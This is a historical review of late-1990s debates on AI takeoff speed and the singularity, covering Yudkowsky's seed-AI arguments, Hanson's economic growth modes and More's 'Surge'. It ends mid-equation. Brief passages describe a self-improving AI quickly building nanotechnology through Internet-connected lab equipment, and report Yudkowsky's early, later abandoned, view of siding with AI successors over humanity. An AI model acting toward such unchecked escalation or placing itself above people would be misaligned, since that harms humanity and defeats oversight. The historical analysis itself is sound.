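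Self-improvement can still stall. If a gain of 10 points allows a gain of 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total never exceeds 20, and the program has reached what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If each gain allows another at least as large, improvement sustains itself. He called the level where this starts the "Transcend Point".

Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to stall and then jump. He argued that a program that doesn't understand its own architecture can only tune the parts it has, and that tuning eventually stops producing improvements. Once it understands the architecture, it can design new abilities for itself or write an entirely better AI, and "it will go all the way". As a precedent he cited EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that improved its own rules of thumb but could not program new subject areas for itself. By Yudkowsky's account, it had stalled at this point.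 He predicted a long halt at the architectural stage, then a "sharp snap upwards" that would begin below human intelligence, pass it rapidly and stop far above it. At that level the AI could design new hardware, and power would start to rise as well.

The definition of the Transcend Point compares the sizes of successive gains, not the time each takes, so it doesn't by itself settle the speed. In Yudkowsky's scheme, the speed comes from confining the early gains to software, so that the only delay is the program's own computing time. He gave a time scale in a message to Hanson that he forwarded to the list on 1 October. *AI big wins* (Yudkowsky 1998) describes a series of AIs written by people, each of which would either reach its full potential in a run of a few hours at most or get stuck in a run that would take centuries to finish. People watching would see one model after another stall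 during years of human programming, until one reached its full potential within hours.

Yudkowsky argued that human progress doesn't follow this pattern because a society averages over very different minds. A breakthrough doesn't keep compounding, because a genius has only so many initial insights and eventually passes his prime, and a bottleneck doesn't last, because another genius comes along. A single program has no other minds to even out its progress. The explanation is plausible, but it suggests that a world with many different AIs, each stuck at a different point, would also progress fairly steadily.

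Yudkowsky wrote that the positive feedback arrives after the AI has the ability that people use to design programs. This is a real difference between a seed AI and everything before it, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be. Hanson found the argument muddled. He wrote that people had long lived with positive feedback and long been modifying AI architectures, and that neither fact suggested a break with history. Yudkowsky replied by returning to how power, optimisation and intelligence together determine the AI's path. When Hanson asked where the estimates came from, if not from comparison with other growing intelligences, Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". The design was a half-written document at the time, and nobody had run any part of it as a self-improving program.

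Yudkowsky was more careful than his tone suggests. On 10 September he listed the sequence he expected and wrote "Begin guesses" partway down. The architectural bottleneck, the rise to human intelligence and the claim that human intelligence is easy to enhance came before those words. The sudden snap to far above human level and the new hardware came after them. These guesses included the part of the theory that Hanson and More disputed most. In *Singularity Analysis* he also attached "no great force" to his belief that architecture would be the last bottleneck.

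### Could human level be a natural stopping place?

Yudkowsky also made a stronger case than More had for AI stalling at human level. He observed that all humans have roughly the same intelligence. This might be a coincidence, but if it marks a point where all kinds of minds get stuck, human level would be a sensible guess for where AIs would stop.

He answered that a process directed by the genes wires the brain, not the person whose brain it is. He called this process the "neural programmer". It can tune circuits but probably can't invent new architectures, so the human plateau may only show where that much simpler process gets stuck. Evolution also stopped enlarging the brain for a reason that wouldn't apply to a machine. By his figure, the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and extra neurons would not have helped enough to make up for the additional food they needed.

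Yudkowsky went further and asserted that adding neurons to a mental ability improves it considerably, giving faster and wider search and a finer grasp of detail. He cited evidence he had "personally witnessed", but granted that the claim would be hard to prove without more experiments. The point about wiring doesn't depend on that evidence. It removes one reason to expect AIs to stop at human level, but a program might still stop there, or well below, for other reasons.

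### A machine with a hundred times the brain's power

The best part of Yudkowsky's case is an example about inefficient software. Sceptics usually granted that there would be enough hardware and asked whether people would know how to program it. Yudkowsky instead asked how much hardware a badly designed seed AI would need. Even a crude, almost unconscious version might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Twenty years later, such a program could occupy a tenth of the Internet and still run very slowly.

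If the AI nevertheless reaches the Transcend Point and rewrites itself to be as efficient as the brain, its earlier abilities will need only one hundredth of the machine. It can use the rest for wider searches, new abilities, or thinking roughly a hundred times faster. Yudkowsky argued that by the time it had filled this spare capacity, it would probably have found a still more efficient design and freed more, all on the same hardware.

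He contrasted this with a seed AI whose human programmers had done better than the neural programmer. Such an AI might match human ability with a tenth of the brain's power.

| | Wasteful seed AI | Efficient seed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power it has (brain = 1) | 100 | 0.1 |
| Power its first abilities occupy | 100 | 0.1 |
| Power they occupy once it has made the gains within its reach | 1 | 0.1 |
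| Power left for further gains | 99 | 0 |

The comparison implies that bad programming delays the start of the process but makes the eventual jump larger, because more of the machine's capacity has been going to waste. Difficult software is normally a reason to expect slow progress, as in Vinge's Murphy's Counterpoint, but in Yudkowsky's example it also makes a sudden jump larger.

Yudkowsky conceded the case of the efficient program to More. Such a program has no spare power and may be unable to find a better design than its creators did. If the quantities happened to balance exactly, he wrote, it could remain at human level for years, "through two or three additional doublings of power". He thought it would eventually break through, within ten years at most.

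He didn't derive the ten-year limit, but it makes sense if computer power doubles every eighteen months. The program would then go from 10% of the brain's power to 80% in four and a half years, and to about ten times the brain's power in ten years. The limit assumes that hardware keeps improving at its past rate, an assumption Eugene Leitl had disputed on the list two years earlier. It also assumes that what the program lacks is computing power. If it lacks an idea instead, ten years of faster chips may not help.

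Later writers would count a ten-year wait at human level as part of a soft takeoff, even if a sudden jump followed. Yudkowsky did not dwell on this. Elsewhere in *Singularity Analysis* he considered a bottleneck that would leave mildly superhuman minds living alongside people. He called it "slightly plausible" and, a few lines later, "improbability verging on blasphemy".

The example of the wasteful program has weaknesses too. The brain shows that human intelligence can run on one brain's worth of power, but not that a crude program could discover how, especially when it would run extremely slowly through every step of the early redesign. It is also uncertain how much intelligence the freed capacity would add. Yudkowsky pointed to chess computers, which play qualitatively better when they search more positions. More had already answered with Vinge's own example of a dog whose mind runs very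 fast but who still can't play chess.

### From one hour to one year

On 18 September Yudkowsky said he thought that, with computing power equal to one human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could have an AI of superhuman scientific and technological ability running within five years. The singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later". With much less computing power, such as a large share of the Internet of 1998, building the AI would take ten years. He said that this needed no technical progress in any field but his own, and that humanity had passed the point of no return in 1996. He said he believed in the singularity because he thought he could bring it about, though he didn't claim to be the only one who could.

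The hour and the year cover the physical change as well as the rise in intelligence. In a message to Hanson the day before, Yudkowsky had described a very fast path from about five times human intelligence to nanotechnology and billions of times human intelligence. The AI would solve a set of research problems, such as how proteins fold. It would then make the first self-copying molecular machine, using an existing protein synthesiser or a scanning tunnelling microscope like one already connected to the Internet. He relied on Drexler for the feasibility of these last steps and described his own knowledge of the subject as an amateur's. He had earlier published a series of shrinking doubling times, but he now called it an illustration and did not base the forecast on it.

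These forecasts depended on conditions that were never met. Nobody gave Yudkowsky a Manhattan Project, so his five-year forecast was never tested. In June 1999 a member of the list asked him whether he had started to build the AI. Yudkowsky replied that he still needed massive hardware, volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and a willing community of programmers. Nine months earlier he had thought that the world's existing computers would be enough. He feared that chip makers would lose their market because ordinary programs no longer used all the speed that new chips could offer. He was therefore designing a new programming language, in the hope that word processors and accounting programs written in it would sustain demand for faster chips.

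Yudkowsky's estimate of the effort needed also changed quickly, going within about two years from a Manhattan Project to an AI industry to a single team. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set a target of 2010 for a seed AI, or preferably 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnological weapons could destroy humanity. He stressed that these were goals, not the most likely dates. He wrote that a private effort would probably be too slow and that the work would need an open-source project with a whole AI industry around it. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he added a note that much of the plan was obsolete, because a private research team might manage a seed AI with fewer resources than he had thought. Both target years passed without a seed AI of the kind he described. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*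 (Yampolskiy, 2015) later surveyed the computational limits on self-improving programs.

### Moravec and Drexler as allies

When Hanson described Yudkowsky as the only person there willing to defend explosive growth, Yudkowsky objected to the implication that he was alone. He said that people who worked on the relevant technologies shared his view, and named Hans Moravec and Drexler as believers in a "Strong Singularity". He couldn't think of a major technologist in the field who had heard of the strong version and preferred the soft one.

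Moravec's published equations support part of the claim, because they can lead to a runaway. On that question he is closer to Yudkowsky than to Hanson. But the equations describe the knowledge and computers of the entire world, and they include no seed AI that crosses a threshold. Their curves rise smoothly, with no bottleneck or sudden jump. They also don't set a speed, since their unit of time could be a month or a century.

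There is less evidence that Drexler supported a fast transition. Hanson did not know of Drexler publicly defending one, and Yudkowsky cited him only on nanotechnology and the enormous computing power it would allow. That work helps support the final step, in which the AI acquires new hardware, but it is not evidence that a program would leap from below human intelligence to far above it in a few hours.

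### Why he wanted it to happen quickly

Unlike Vinge, who expected a hard takeoff but hoped for a soft one, Yudkowsky welcomed the sudden jump he expected. In the symposium comment, he asked whether the singularity was a good thing and answered "Yes". He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity, and that if he had to choose between people and their successors, he would side with the successors.

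He reasoned that moral questions have true answers, and that a superintelligence would be better than people at finding them and acting on them. It would also think of any sound argument against its own conduct. He also thought it dangerous to give an AI fixed goals, such as serving humans, because the meaning of the words could shift as the program rewrote itself. He saw that his argument fails if morality depends on the observer, and wrote that he "could be suicidally wrong" in that case.

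Yudkowsky also did not claim to know that anyone would survive. In *Singularity Analysis* he wrote that survival depended on whether superintelligences would need our atoms, whether they would value us, and whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed the atoms and didn't value the people, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question and said he had no idea of the answers. On this view a slower transition had little benefit, since people should not steer the result and a long Horizon gave them more time to destroy themselves.

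Yudkowsky soon gave up this position. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he separated the question of whether a superhuman mind would benefit the world from that of how to create one, and set out to describe the design features that would make it benevolent.

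## Hanson's case from economic growth

While Yudkowsky forecast what a program could do to itself, Robin Hanson asked how it would affect the world economy. He thought many people on the list were mistaking a one-time rise in the level of output for a lasting rise in its growth rate.

In his symposium comment, Hanson applied the distinction to thinking. A mind that becomes smarter, or runs on a faster clock, finishes some calculations sooner. This makes everything that depends on those calculations cheaper, so the world can produce more from the same resources. But this is a one-time fall in cost, so it produces a single jump in output.

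In the earlier example, an economy that grows 3 percent a year gains 50 percent all at once. This puts it about 14 years ahead of its old path, and the lead stays at 14 years. A tenfold gain would put it about 78 years ahead and astonish the people who lived through it, but the growth rate would still return to 3 percent.

The growth rate itself rises only if the gains are repeated. A 50 percent gain every 14 years would lift average growth from 3 percent to about 6. For growth to keep accelerating, the gains would have to get larger or come at ever shorter intervals, as in Yudkowsky's series of halving times. Hanson doubted that they would, partly because people tend to make the easiest improvements first. He accepted that growth might speed up as the world economy gets larger, in which case even a one-time gain would speed up later growth somewhat. But that effect had operated for millennia,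 so he saw no reason to expect more from it than the acceleration already seen in history.

### The market for investment capital

Hanson's June 1998 essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, sets out what a technology would have to do to raise the growth rate. He treats growth as the outcome of a market in investment capital. Capital here means anything that helps make things people want, including a musician's skills, and part of it goes into making more capital. Technology determines the demand for investment, because it determines which projects are possible and how much each would return. The supply depends on human nature, since somebody has to consume less now to invest.

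Hanson wrote the supply side as

r = p + a·g.

Here r is the yearly return that investors require, p is the rate at which they discount the future, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and a measures their aversion to risk. Hanson set p at 3 percent and a at 1. With consumption per person growing 2 percent a year, as in 1995, investors would require a return of 5 percent. He took the discount rate from evolutionary theory. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should have led parents to value resources for a child a generation later about half as much as resources for themselves now. A discount rate of 3 percent a year produces that halving in 23 years.

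Two more equations connect returns with growth. Let A be the total yearly return on capital, i the share of it that the investor keeps, s the share of capital that people devote to making more capital, and n the growth of population, which was 1.4 percent in 1995. Then r = i·A and g + n = s·A. With a = 1, the three equations combine to give

g + n = (p − n) · σ/(1 − σ), where σ = s/i.

Hanson's savings fraction, σ, is a ratio that compares what people save with the share of returns that investors keep. Growth becomes enormous as σ approaches 100 percent. The table uses his values for p and n.

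| Savings fraction | Return to investors | Growth of total consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 68% (1995) | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| 90% | 16% | 14% |
| 99% | 160% | 158% |

The upper rows of the table show what Hanson called the slow mode. When technology improves there, investors see slightly better returns and save much more, and the extra saving keeps the return close to the level set by human impatience. In the fast mode, near the bottom, people already invest almost everything they can, limited only by the world's wealth. Further improvements in technology then raise returns and speed up growth.

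Hanson inferred from historical growth rates that the savings fraction was 34 percent in 1825, 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995. It had risen by about a fifth of a percentage point a year, and at that pace it would reach 100 percent around 2150. Ordinary progress might therefore bring the fast mode in about a century and a half.

### What could bring the switch forward

A single technology might do it sooner, but Hanson set demanding conditions. Making the best projects far more profitable would not be enough, because nobody owns the right to most future projects. Rivals compete to start them first, and the competition uses up the extra profit. Microsoft's operating system gave it many attractive investments that nobody else could make, but several firms had already spent heavily competing to own the dominant system. Hanson thought a technology might have no effect on growth if investors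 saw it coming and it improved only a moderate number of projects.

Growth depends on the worst project that anyone still undertakes, because that project sets the market return. To raise that return greatly, a technology must improve almost every form of capital, since any input that lags will hold back the others. Investment must also benefit outsiders on balance. If it harms them, even an economy that saves everything can't reach the steep part of the supply curve. Finally, population growth must stay below about twice its 1998 rate.

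No technology had yet met these conditions. Hanson did not rule out that one might, but he asked anyone who expected this to explain why in standard economic terms.

Nick Bostrom proposed superintelligence and nanotechnology together as a candidate in July 1998, in the commentary that the journal published with Hanson's essay. He thought the two combined would be broad enough, and that either would soon lead to the other. Hanson agreed that they would be broad enough but doubted that early breakthroughs in either field would quickly lead to more advanced ones.

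Bostrom's criticism of the date was more damaging. Apart from a very crude estimate for 1750, the trend rested on three data points, and he asked how much different assumptions would change the date. With a discount rate of 2 percent instead of 3, Hanson's method gives a date of about 2060, and with 4 percent it gives about 2240. Hanson did not dispute that the extrapolation was "especially problematic", and said he had included it mainly to show where the economy had been within his model.

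The following year a reader named Billy Brown questioned using economic growth as a measure. He argued that if nanotechnology made cars cost pennies, life would improve enormously even with modest growth in national output. Hanson replied that such a fall in prices would show up in official statistics as very fast growth, and that the two sides disagreed precisely about whether prices would fall so quickly. Brown conceded the point.

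### A history of growth modes

By the time Bostrom objected, Hanson had made a second forecast. On 5 June 1998, he told the list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) that the world economy might switch to a faster kind of growth within about 50 years, and that it would then double in between one month and four years. He gave his reasons on a web page whose address ended in "longgrow", which he cited against Yudkowsky in September. The page became a paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which he revised several times up to the end of 2000.

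The paper treats economic history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which Hanson called growth modes. He used 54 estimates of world output covering two million years, most from the economist Brad De Long. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later credited Hanson with being the first to study output rather than population over such a span. The difference is small for the distant past, because De Long had calculated those output figures from population.

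Hanson first added up four exponential curves. He then tried a formula that lets the change from one mode to the next be abrupt or gradual. If x and y are the contributions of the old mode and the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

With a = 1, this is an ordinary sum. With a very large a, the economy switches at once to whichever mode is bigger, and with a small a, the two blend slowly. (This a is unrelated to risk aversion.) The best-fit value of a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson explained the difference by arguing that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry complemented each other.

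The May 2000 version gives these results. The first row is the growth of animal brains, which isn't economic. Hanson included it as the process that came before human expansion.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | not known | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
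| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times | over 9.2 |

The last row looks wrong, since world output was then doubling about every 15 years and industry had begun long before 2020. Hal Finney asked in a reply to Hanson whether farming could really still be larger than industry. Hanson answered that the world was in the middle of a slow transition, with growth at only about half its final rate. In the revised paper, he conceded that much of the modern economy outside farming must therefore belong to the "old" mode. He tentatively suggested that the new mode might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double.

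### What the pattern implies for a next mode

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the three ratios in the table, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The date is harder to estimate. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson got dates between 2067 and 2120 by counting in other ways, and his final estimate was that the transition would come within the next century.

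Hanson's forecasts changed from one version to the next. His page of abstracts, *The Economics of Science Fiction*, still gives a range of one month to four years for the September 1998 version, so this milder forecast was current during the symposium. In December 2000, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. In *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Finney (2004) forwarded to the list a later essay in which Hanson narrowed the figure further.

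| Hanson's forecast | When faster growth begins | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Capital model, June 1998 | About 2150 | No figure |
| Growth modes, June and September 1998 | Within about 50 years | One month to four years |
| Growth modes, May 2000 | Within a century | Perhaps as short as two weeks |
| Growth modes, December 2000 | Within a century | Days |
| Essay of 2004 | Within about 70 years | 7 to 16 days |

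Hanson tested his models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with the twentieth century. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold. The formula with adjustable transitions, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the industrial transition around 2060. But its estimate of the doubling time for industry was almost the same as the estimate from the full data, so he concluded that the method estimated growth rates better than dates.

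The test gives little support to the most dramatic forecast, about two weeks, because that figure comes from the formula that predicted the century less well. The simple sum allows anything from about 18 days to four years.

### Fast growth without a sudden leap

Hanson (2000), in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, told the list that he was basically predicting a singularity within a century, and three weeks later he called it a "fantastic and radical prediction". He is nonetheless easy to mistake for someone who expected the future to resemble the recent past.

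What he denied was a sudden leap in the level of output or ability. On 10 September 1998 Hanson reminded Yudkowsky that the number of Cro-Magnons had not increased a hundredfold in a few years. Whatever breakthrough had made them possible changed how fast they could multiply, and their numbers still had to build up. He accepted that history suggests future increases in growth rates, but he saw little support there for "AI gods in a few weeks". (Yudkowsky rejected the whole comparison between human history and a self-improving program.)

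Hanson's distinction is real but less reassuring than it seems. Suppose a new sector makes up a millionth of the world economy and doubles every 2.3 weeks. It needs 20 doublings, or about 46 weeks, to match the rest of the economy. It grows by about a third each week, with no sudden leap, but someone who watched only the total would see a change of less than 4 percent in the first eight months.

Hanson expected more warning than this because he assumed that the next mode would blend with industry as gradually as industry had blended with farming. In the essay that Finney forwarded, he imagined growth of 6 percent in 2040, 8 percent in 2042, 14 percent in 2043, 50 percent in 2044 and 500 percent in 2046. A change spread over several years is a soft takeoff by the usual definition, though this one ends with faster growth than most believers in a hard takeoff had specified.

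When Finney suggested in 1999 that ever faster growth modes would soon add up to a true singularity, Hanson answered that four known modes might justify projecting one or two more, but not dozens.

### Machines that replace workers

Finney noticed a tension in Hanson's argument when he forwarded the 2004 essay. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson had written that the world needs a long time to absorb even a very useful technology, and that no single technology was likely to push the economy into fast growth. Finney asked how uploads or some other computer technology could now do so.

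The essay suggests that a machine able to do almost everything a worker does would come close to the breadth that the capital model requires. Machines have mostly helped people do their jobs, which makes human labour more valuable, and the human population can grow only slowly. About 70 percent of world income pays for labour, so a machine that could do workers' jobs would affect nearly every kind of production, and firms could build such machines as fast as the economy needed them.

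Hanson had described such a case four years before the symposium, in the *Extropy* article *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994). He supposed that people learn to copy a brain into a computer before they understand intelligence well enough to program it. He expected "a sharp transition" once investors saw that they could profit from uploads. An upload can copy itself, and the copy doesn't need twenty years of upbringing and training. His example was a contract lawyer who is willing to be copied as long as the copy can earn enough to find life worth living. A few such uploads would keep making copies until the wages of contract lawyers fell to the lowest level any of them would accept. The number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build brains and bodies for them, provided somebody paid for them. Wages would fall for everyone, even though total wealth would rise.

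Even here Hanson allowed for delay, since employers need time to absorb new workers and most jobs have to be learned from colleagues. But he warned that postponing uploads would make the transition more sudden, because computers would be cheaper and faster by then. According to *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, he argued in another 1994 *Extropy* piece that nanotechnology, by contrast, would bring a less sudden transition than Eric Drexler feared.

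Eleven days after the open discussion ended, Hanson (1998) announced a formal model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The model allowed machines to take over human jobs, and it showed that steady growth rates "could easily rise by an order of magnitude or more". A tenfold rise would shorten a doubling time of 15 years to about 18 months. Hanson said he had chosen a simple kind of model to give a lower bound on growth.

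Later economic work supports the mechanism but shows how sensitive it is to the returns on capital. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very well for labour, because more capital then produces more output, which pays for more capital. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that this result depends on an exact balance. In a model where output is proportional to K^α, and K is all capital, including the machines that replace workers, the acceleration fades if α is slightly below 1, because each addition to capital contributes less than the last, while output goes to infinity in a finite time if α is above 1. Replacing workers therefore removes one limit on growth, but how fast growth then becomes depends on returns that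 nobody could measure in 1998.

### Three or four modes are very few

The argument from growth modes rests on less evidence than its figures suggest. Only two of the transitions, to farming and to industry, belong to economic history. The third ratio compares the spread of hunters with the growth of animal brains. As the Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* points out, Hanson simply guessed that the next jump would fall in the range of the earlier ones. A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI*, a post on the website LessWrong, adds that so few intervals are very weak evidence of when a transition is due, so direct evidence about AI should easily outweigh them.

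The regularity also depends on choices about very old data. In March 2000 the fit had two modes before farming, and the second was only about ten times faster than the first. Hanson then replaced forty-year-old estimates of prehistoric population with newer ones, which left a single hunting mode, and used brain size as the mode before it. Every speed-up came out between 140 and 250 only after these changes. He had good reason to prefer the newer estimates, but another such revision could remove the pattern. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he admitted that the data on animals, foragers and early farmers were "pretty poor".

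There may not have been separate modes. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted population and output with a single curve that accelerates continuously and becomes infinite around 2052, give or take ten years. Hanson had tried a simple curve of this kind and found an average error of 10 percent, against 1.8 percent for his four exponentials. But a closer fit was to be expected, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that Hanson and nearly everyone else in this literature lacked a systematic way to measure fit. The blog post *A note on historical economic growth* leaves open whether industry was a new mode, as Hanson's forecast of another jump requires,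 or part of a continuous acceleration.

Growth within an era may not be exponential either. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. This weakens the assumption that each mode has a natural growth rate, but it doesn't refute Hanson's curves, because productivity is only one source of output.

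A critic on the web page *Hyperbolic growth* points out that the world economy grew about 6 percent a year around 1965 but only about 3.5 percent three doublings later. In Hanson's preferred model, growth should have been rising towards about 12 percent, the rate implied by a doubling time of 6.3 years, and should have been about halfway there by 2020. This counts more against his estimate of industry's doubling time than against the idea of a next growth mode. If the true doubling time is 15 years, industry grew only about 60 times faster than farming, and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, as in past transitions, would give the next economy a doubling time of three weeks to three months.

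## The case that people, institutions and physical work set the pace

An economy that doubled every few weeks, as in Hanson's later forecasts, would have to build, hire, sell and settle disputes at that speed. Max More doubted that this would happen. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity", he told the 1998 symposium. He meant that progress would become far faster than anything people were used to, but not so abruptly that all the old rules stopped applying.

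Max More disputed two assumptions he saw in Vinge's forecast. The first is that superintelligence follows quickly and almost automatically once AI reaches human level. The second is that everything changes within hours, days or at most a few weeks once a greater-than-human intelligence exists. Someone can reject either assumption and still accept the other.

### From human level to superintelligence

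Most people who heard Vinge's argument doubted that a machine would ever match a person, but More noticed that they had less trouble with the next step, from human-level to superhuman intelligence. More had the opposite doubts. He was sure that human-level AI would come, and he accepted that faster hardware would then produce Vinge's weak superhumanity. But he argued that a very fast human mind would still have a limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning. It would also need slower minds to cooperate, and it would have to run experiments and wait for the results.

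An invented example shows how much the waiting could matter. Suppose a research project takes ten years, four of them spent thinking and six spent building equipment, running experiments and dealing with other people. A mind that thinks a million times faster would do the thinking in about two minutes, but the project would still take six years, which is only about 1.7 times as fast.

Vinge's argument about simulation challenges the six-year figure. If a machine can test most of its ideas in a simulated world, it can skip many experiments. Skipping nine tenths of the slow work would cut the project to about seven months, and research would go 17 times as fast. Vinge and More therefore disagreed about how much of the slow work a better mind could skip, and neither offered an estimate. The amount probably varies by field, since a simulation can replace an experiment only where people already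 know enough to compute the result.

More also thought the effect of superfast minds would depend on how many there were. A few would make little difference to the world. Millions working together on science and technology would bring "impressively swift improvements" but no radical discontinuity. He also argued that people could match the speed of a single AI by dividing a problem among many researchers.

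Besides his main reply that an AI could read and edit its own code, Yudkowsky answered the last point by arguing that extra minds can't make up for coarse concepts. In his example, six billion people may know a trillion words between them, but an AI that has heard only a hundred words is better off if it has worked out the concept of a letter. The example is good, though it assumes that the AI finds the better concept. Yudkowsky and More both thought the machine would need better ideas. More had said that faster thinking would not make a major difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

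More accepted that once superintelligence existed, the next level should be easier to reach, just as people would find it easier than any animal to build a superior mind. He questioned only whether the first jump would come quickly and without much effort. Very large gains "might take years or decades or even centuries", which would still be rapid by historical standards. He gave no calculation for this range. All of it counts as a soft takeoff, although people would experience a change over years very differently from one over centuries.

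### From superintelligence to a changed world

More found the second assumption even less plausible, and he thought computer scientists were more inclined to make it than economists. He expected that even if a mind far beyond the human level appeared suddenly, its effects on the world would be continuous.

More asked how a superintelligence would get anything done. He argued that it would need plenty of money and would have to work with people, corporations and other machines, mostly at their slower pace. As it became part of the economy, it would speed up other activities, but the economy as a whole only "fractionally". He also thought it was wrong to compare a superintelligence with an unaided human, because by the time one existed, its rivals would be billions of people with technologically enhanced abilities, working in corporations linked by planning and supply-chain software.

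Max More argued that the speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. A lone superintelligence would not accelerate the economy much. But he thought superintelligence would most likely come from a closer integration of people and machines. In that case it could spread quickly, and change would be faster. Physical change would still take time unless mature nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence did.

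The argument is strongest against predictions that a singularity would take hours or days. It is weaker as a case for decades, because people whose help is needed can sometimes be persuaded to work faster than usual. A client with enough money, for example, can get a factory to work nights. Dan Clemmensen's 1996 timetable relied on this.

### How long computers took to show up in the figures

More's main evidence came from business computing. Companies had used computers for decades, he wrote in 1998, but productivity had apparently begun to improve only in the previous few years, as firms redesigned their work to suit the machines.

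More repeated the point four years later in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), an exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil about when the singularity will happen and what kind of event it will be. More now dated the computer's visible effect on productivity and growth to the mid-1990s. He complained that most projections are purely technical and leave out the economic, political, cultural and psychological factors that could slow progress or weaken its impact. He blamed the same oversight for many dot-com failures, since those companies had needed consumers to make major changes in their behaviour.

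When the gains did arrive, the Foresight Institute asked in one item whether the "New Economy" was an early sign of the coming singularity. It quoted a *Boston Globe* report that Alan Greenspan, then head of the American central bank, was increasingly convinced that the surge in productivity would last. But Greenspan compared the surge with the railroads, which had raised growth for a considerable time before the pace slowed again, as it would with Hanson's one-time gain in the level of output, spread over many years.

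The lag is evidence that organisations can take decades to adapt to a useful machine. But its length can't be used to measure how slow they were, because the machines were changing too. The computers of the 1960s were weak and expensive, so part of the delay may have come from the technology, as Hal Finney had suggested to Hanson.

In the same exchange More now described a surge as one kind of singularity, a historically brief passage from the human condition to a posthuman one, in which the rate of change need not come near infinity. He thought different people could be at different stages of it at the same time, and that very long lives would probably come before superintelligence. He expected the surge no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. He hoped this was too pessimistic, since he would be in his eighties or nineties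 by then.

Kurzweil replied that his own models implied "at least a 'surge'" in the first half of the century, and he did not believe that society could hold it back. He argued that two world wars, the Cold War and the Great Depression had hardly disturbed the long-run trends, and that after each recession the economy had returned to the path it would have followed without one. He compared ethical and legal obstacles to stones in a river, with the water flowing around them.

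This answers More's worry about cultural revolt better than his point about productivity. A trend can survive shocks whatever determines its slope. By Kurzweil's own figures, computer power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2002. Economic growth had not sped up nearly as much. Everything Kurzweil cited is compatible with More's explanation that people and firms limit how much of the new power turns into economic output.

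### Curves that level off

Alexander Chislenko doubted the singularity because of how forecasters choose which trends to follow. He told the symposium that over 25 years he had changed his mind several times about which trend to watch, as had everyone else. People first worried about the population explosion, which for a while followed a hyperbolic "law". When population growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed too, they turned to the expansion into space and then to computer memory and speed. Chislenko thought it natural that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it is the hottest trend of the moment, and that all of history then looks like a preparation for that one explosion. He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

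He also explained why more computing power might not be enough. If people can now model the intelligence of a small insect, and computers become a million times faster over the next forty years, the result is "a lot of very fast insects". Anything better needs new design methods, which either slow humans must invent or an automatic process must evolve. Evolution by trial and error is slow when each trial takes a long time, as with a spaceship's control system. It is dangerous when failures are deadly, so people would hesitate to use it for nuclear power plants or heart transplants.

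Vinge agreed that fashion influences which trends people watch, but he thought computing deserved its special place because powerful computation, unlike population or energy use, plausibly leads to superhuman intelligence. That is a fair reply, but Chislenko's history is still a warning about extrapolation. It doesn't suggest that progress as a whole slows down, since a new trend took over each time. Chislenko expected periods of increasingly fast growth in many fields, too fast for ordinary people to follow, but no single point at which everything changes.

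Peter McCluskey thought the idea of a singularity helped people to expect change to follow an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, instead of a straight line. But he feared that the word's mathematical associations encouraged people with apocalyptic leanings to imagine a vertical step.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that every singularity "can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that there is always such a term. He meant that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that tried to take off by itself.

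Benford wrote no equation, but Moravec's runaway case shows the idea. The equation dx/dt = x² reaches infinity at t = 1 when x starts at 1. Subtract a resistance that grows even faster than the growth term:

dx/dt = x² − r·x³.

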